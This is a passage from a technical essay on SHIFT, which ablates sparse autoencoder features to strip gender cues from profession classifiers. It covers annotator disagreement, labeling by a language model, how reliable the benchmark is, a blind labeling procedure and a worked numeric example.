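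On Pythia, the two selections could differ by up to 12 swaps. Their overall accuracy was identical to one decimal place, but their worst-group accuracy differed by 13.1 points. Tests of whether a disputed label matters should therefore measure accuracy separately for each group.

A disputed label matters most when the feature strongly affects the classifier and no other feature carries the same information. When the classifier reads the same layer as the SAE, researchers can calculate a feature's direct effect. Karvonen and colleagues use this formula:

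$$I = (d \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{1} - \bar{a}_{0})$$

Here $d$ is the feature's direction, $P$ is the classifier's weights, and $\bar{a}_1$ and $\bar{a}_0$ are the feature's average activations in the two classes. The first factor measures how far the feature moves the classifier's score, and the second measures how much more active it is in one class than in the other. For features in earlier layers, the gradient estimates that SHIFT already computes can be used instead. Sorting the disputed features by these effects shows which disputes to settle first. To detect redundancy, researchers have to repeat the ablation with the disputed features removed and then with them kept.

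Retraining makes wrongly removing a task-relevant feature less harmful than wrongly keeping a spurious one. If an annotator removes a nursing feature by mistake, the retrained layer can often use other evidence of the profession. But retraining doesn't correct for a gender feature that was wrongly kept. It uses the ambiguous biographies, where gender predicts every label, so it rewards the classifier for relying on whatever gender information is left.

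In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) report an experiment that fits this account. They cut each Pythia SAE to an eighth of its size, so that it could no longer isolate all the information about gender. Ablation then raised accuracy on profession to only 80.5%, and retraining left it at 80.0%. The classifier's predictions still matched the person's gender 68.8% of the time, although accuracy on the worst group rose from 48.6% to 57.1%. With the full SAEs, retraining had raised accuracy on profession from 88.5% to 93.1%.

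### Replacing the human judge

Later studies often leave out the human judge. Muhamed and colleagues used the gender labels to choose features, tried removing between 1 and 200 of them, and kept the number that gave the best accuracy on development data. They report that SAEs specialized for biographies raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% before retraining.

That comparison may not be fair. All six accuracies listed for ordinary SAEs, before and after retraining, match the human-labeled results of Marks and colleagues to the decimal. If the figures come from that earlier paper, the 12.5-point gain reflects both a new type of SAE and a new way of choosing features.

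Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automated test of SAE quality and replaced the human annotator with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. For each feature, the model received five passages and five promoted tokens, then scored the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. The researchers labeled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the prompt where their ratings differed from the model's. After these adjustments, Cohen's kappa between the human and model labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession.

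These figures are modest, and they don't measure agreement between people. They may also be too high if the researchers measured agreement on the same 60 examples they had used to adjust the prompt. With so few examples, each 95% interval extends roughly 0.2 or more in both directions.

Two of the judge's rules could also change which features it removes. Because the model often missed real connections, the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as related, even though a feature can score 1 when none of its examples is directly about the concept. The model must also label a feature unrelated to every concept if it can't find a coherent description, so the version that removes features unrelated to the profession would remove these features too, whereas SHIFT's human judges kept such features.

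The researchers found that the filter had little effect on which SAEs did well, with a correlation of 0.81 across SAEs between scores before and after filtering. This is a good reason to skip the language model when comparing SAEs, since the test then takes seconds. But the correlation doesn't show that the two versions removed the same features, or that either removed the ones a person would choose. The Pythia replication shows that quite different removals can produce similar scores.

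Automation also leaves researchers to decide which signal is spurious. The classifiers that Karvonen and colleagues trained on Gemma mostly learned profession instead of gender. To give the test something to correct, the researchers treated profession as the unwanted signal and removed it to improve the prediction of gender. An annotator should therefore remove a nursing feature here that they should keep in the original experiment.

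*From Weights to Concepts* used GPT-5-mini to choose the parts of an image model that represent backgrounds. On a set of birds pictured against the wrong habitat, removing those parts raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number at random lowered it to 45.1%, averaged over five runs. Automated labels can therefore be useful even when nobody knows whether two people would have agreed with them.

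*Aligned Training* still used the SAEBench version of SHIFT in May 2026. Chanin (2026) recommended against it that same month in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, including one SAE that represented those features perfectly. When the test removed ten features, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When it removed 500, better SAEs tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Scores for the same SAE also varied with the random seed, so the scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.03 to 0.09 for the difference to count as real.

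This criticism applies to ranking SAEs by the score. Someone repairing a particular classifier can still use SHIFT, but a good SAEBench score is weak evidence that an SAE's features will be easy to label.

### A procedure for several annotators

A team that wants a reproducible ablation could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the feature list, the dashboards, the instructions and the agreement statistic.
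2. Have at least two people label every feature separately, without seeing each other's labels or any test accuracy.
3. Lock the labels, with a date, before computing accuracy on balanced data.
4. Publish each person's label for every feature, with the reasons behind the disputed ones.
5. Ask a third person to settle the disputes and explain each decision in writing.
6. Repeat the ablation with each annotator's removals, their union, their intersection and the adjudicated set, both with and without retraining.
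7. As controls, remove the whole list and random subsets of it.

**Blind labeling** takes little extra work, and other projects already do it. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a model wrote 191 texts while researchers changed the strength of an SAE feature, and a second annotator judged whether each text showed the feature's effect. The second annotator could not see the first's labels, and the two agreed on 93% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.85. Liu and colleagues also kept their two raters blind.

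At least one SHIFT annotator should also not know which signal the researchers suspect. That person's instructions should describe the task and the permitted evidence without mentioning gender. If this annotator still removes the gender features, the result supports the claim that SHIFT can expose an unexpected signal.

One feature list is probably too short to measure how much this knowledge changes agreement. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) compared an informed and a blind group of three annotators. With 50 items per condition, it could detect only differences of about 0.20 or more in Fleiss' kappa, and it reports the comparison as unresolved. SHIFT's lists are about as short, at 46 and 67 features.

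**Locking the labels.** If annotators disagree about $d$ features, there are $2^d$ possible label sets. The earlier Gemma example, with its invented second annotator, has four disputes and so 16 label sets. Ten disputes would give 1,024. A researcher who can see the test accuracy of each set could pick the best one, perhaps without meaning to, and the reported accuracy would then overstate how well the labels work. Marks and colleagues say they never tuned SHIFT on the balanced data, but readers can check such a statement more easily when the labels are dated before the test.

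Adjudication by a third person produces one usable label set, but it doesn't make the original annotators more reliable. The two results are easy to confuse, as *SADL* (2026), a dataset of distracting objects in photographs, shows. Its two main raters agreed on 77% of labels, with a kappa of 0.534. Their kappas with the adjudicated labels were higher, at 0.674 and 0.718, and the paper takes this as confirmation that adjudication resolves systematic biases.

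Some increase is automatic, however, because an adjudicator who settles a dispute between two labels has to side with one of the raters. If the adjudicators had tossed a coin for each dispute and changed no other labels, each rater would have matched the final labels about 88.5% of the time. That would give a kappa of roughly 0.77, higher than either published figure. The adjudicators probably also changed some labels on which both raters agreed. Those changes may have improved the labels, but the kappas don't measure that. SHIFT researchers should therefore calculate agreement from the original labels only.

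Researchers can run the ablation on several sets of features, including the union and intersection of the annotators' choices. The union contains every feature that at least one annotator would remove, and the intersection contains only those that all of them would remove. In the Gemma example, the union has 45 features and the intersection has 41. If the classifiers perform about equally well whichever set is removed, the disputes don't matter much for this task. If performance differs, removing the disputed features one at a time will usually show which are responsible.

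*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* is a precedent, though it compares two automated methods instead of two people. One method picked features by their effect on the model's output, and the other by how closely their activity tracked a demographic label. The researchers separately removed each method's full set, the features both methods found, and the features only the first found. Removing the first method's features worked better against race and gender stereotypes about professions, but it worsened bias about education, where removing the second method's features worked better. Testing only one method's set would have given a misleading picture of what ablation can do.

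A team using SHIFT may have no balanced data to test on, since the method is meant for that situation. The team can still compare the resulting classifiers on unlabeled text. Only texts where two classifiers' predictions differ can contribute to a difference in accuracy, so if the predictions match on 97% of texts, the accuracies differ by at most three percentage points. The texts should resemble those the classifier will be used on, because a classifier that relies on gender and one that relies on profession could make identical predictions on the ambiguous biographies.

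### A worked example

Suppose a classifier predicts whether someone is a nurse or a professor by adding the contributions of seven features into a score. A feature's gender weight is how far it moves the score toward "nurse" for women and toward "professor" for men. Its profession weight is how far it moves the score toward the correct profession.

| Feature | Gender weight | Profession weight | Annotator A | Annotator B |
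|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 1.0 | 0 | Remove | Remove |
| First names | 0.4 | 0 | Remove | Remove |
| Years and dates | 0 | 0 | Remove | Remove |
| Titles such as "Dr" and "Mrs" | 0.2 | 0.2 | Remove | Keep |
| Caring for patients | 0.4 | 0.3 | Keep | Remove |
| Nursing words | 0 | 0.6 | Keep | Keep |
| Academic words | 0 | 0.6 | Keep | Keep |

Let $g$ and $p$ be the total gender and profession weights of the features that remain, and let random noise with a standard deviation of 1 affect each score. The classifier is then right about female nurses and male professors with probability $\Phi(p+g)$, and about male nurses and female professors with probability $\Phi(p-g)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With four groups of equal size and no retraining, the results are:

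| Features removed | Accuracy on profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 38.2% |
| A's set | 91.8% | 86.4% |
| B's set | 91.5% | 88.5% |
| Intersection | 92.7% | 86.4% |
| Union | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Whole list | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| A's set, but with pronouns kept by mistake | 76.9% | 54.0% |

A and B agree on five of the seven features, for a kappa of 0.42, and their classifiers are almost equally accurate. Someone who copied A's labels but entered the wrong one for pronouns would agree with A on six features, for a kappa of 0.72, but that error would lower overall accuracy by 15 points and worst-group accuracy by 32. The whole-list control does no better than chance, so the labels clearly matter in this example.

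The intersection has the highest overall accuracy, but it leaves a gender weight of 0.6, which retraining on ambiguous biographies could increase. The union leaves no gender weight, so it is the safer choice if the team plans to retrain, even though it starts out about four points less accurate.
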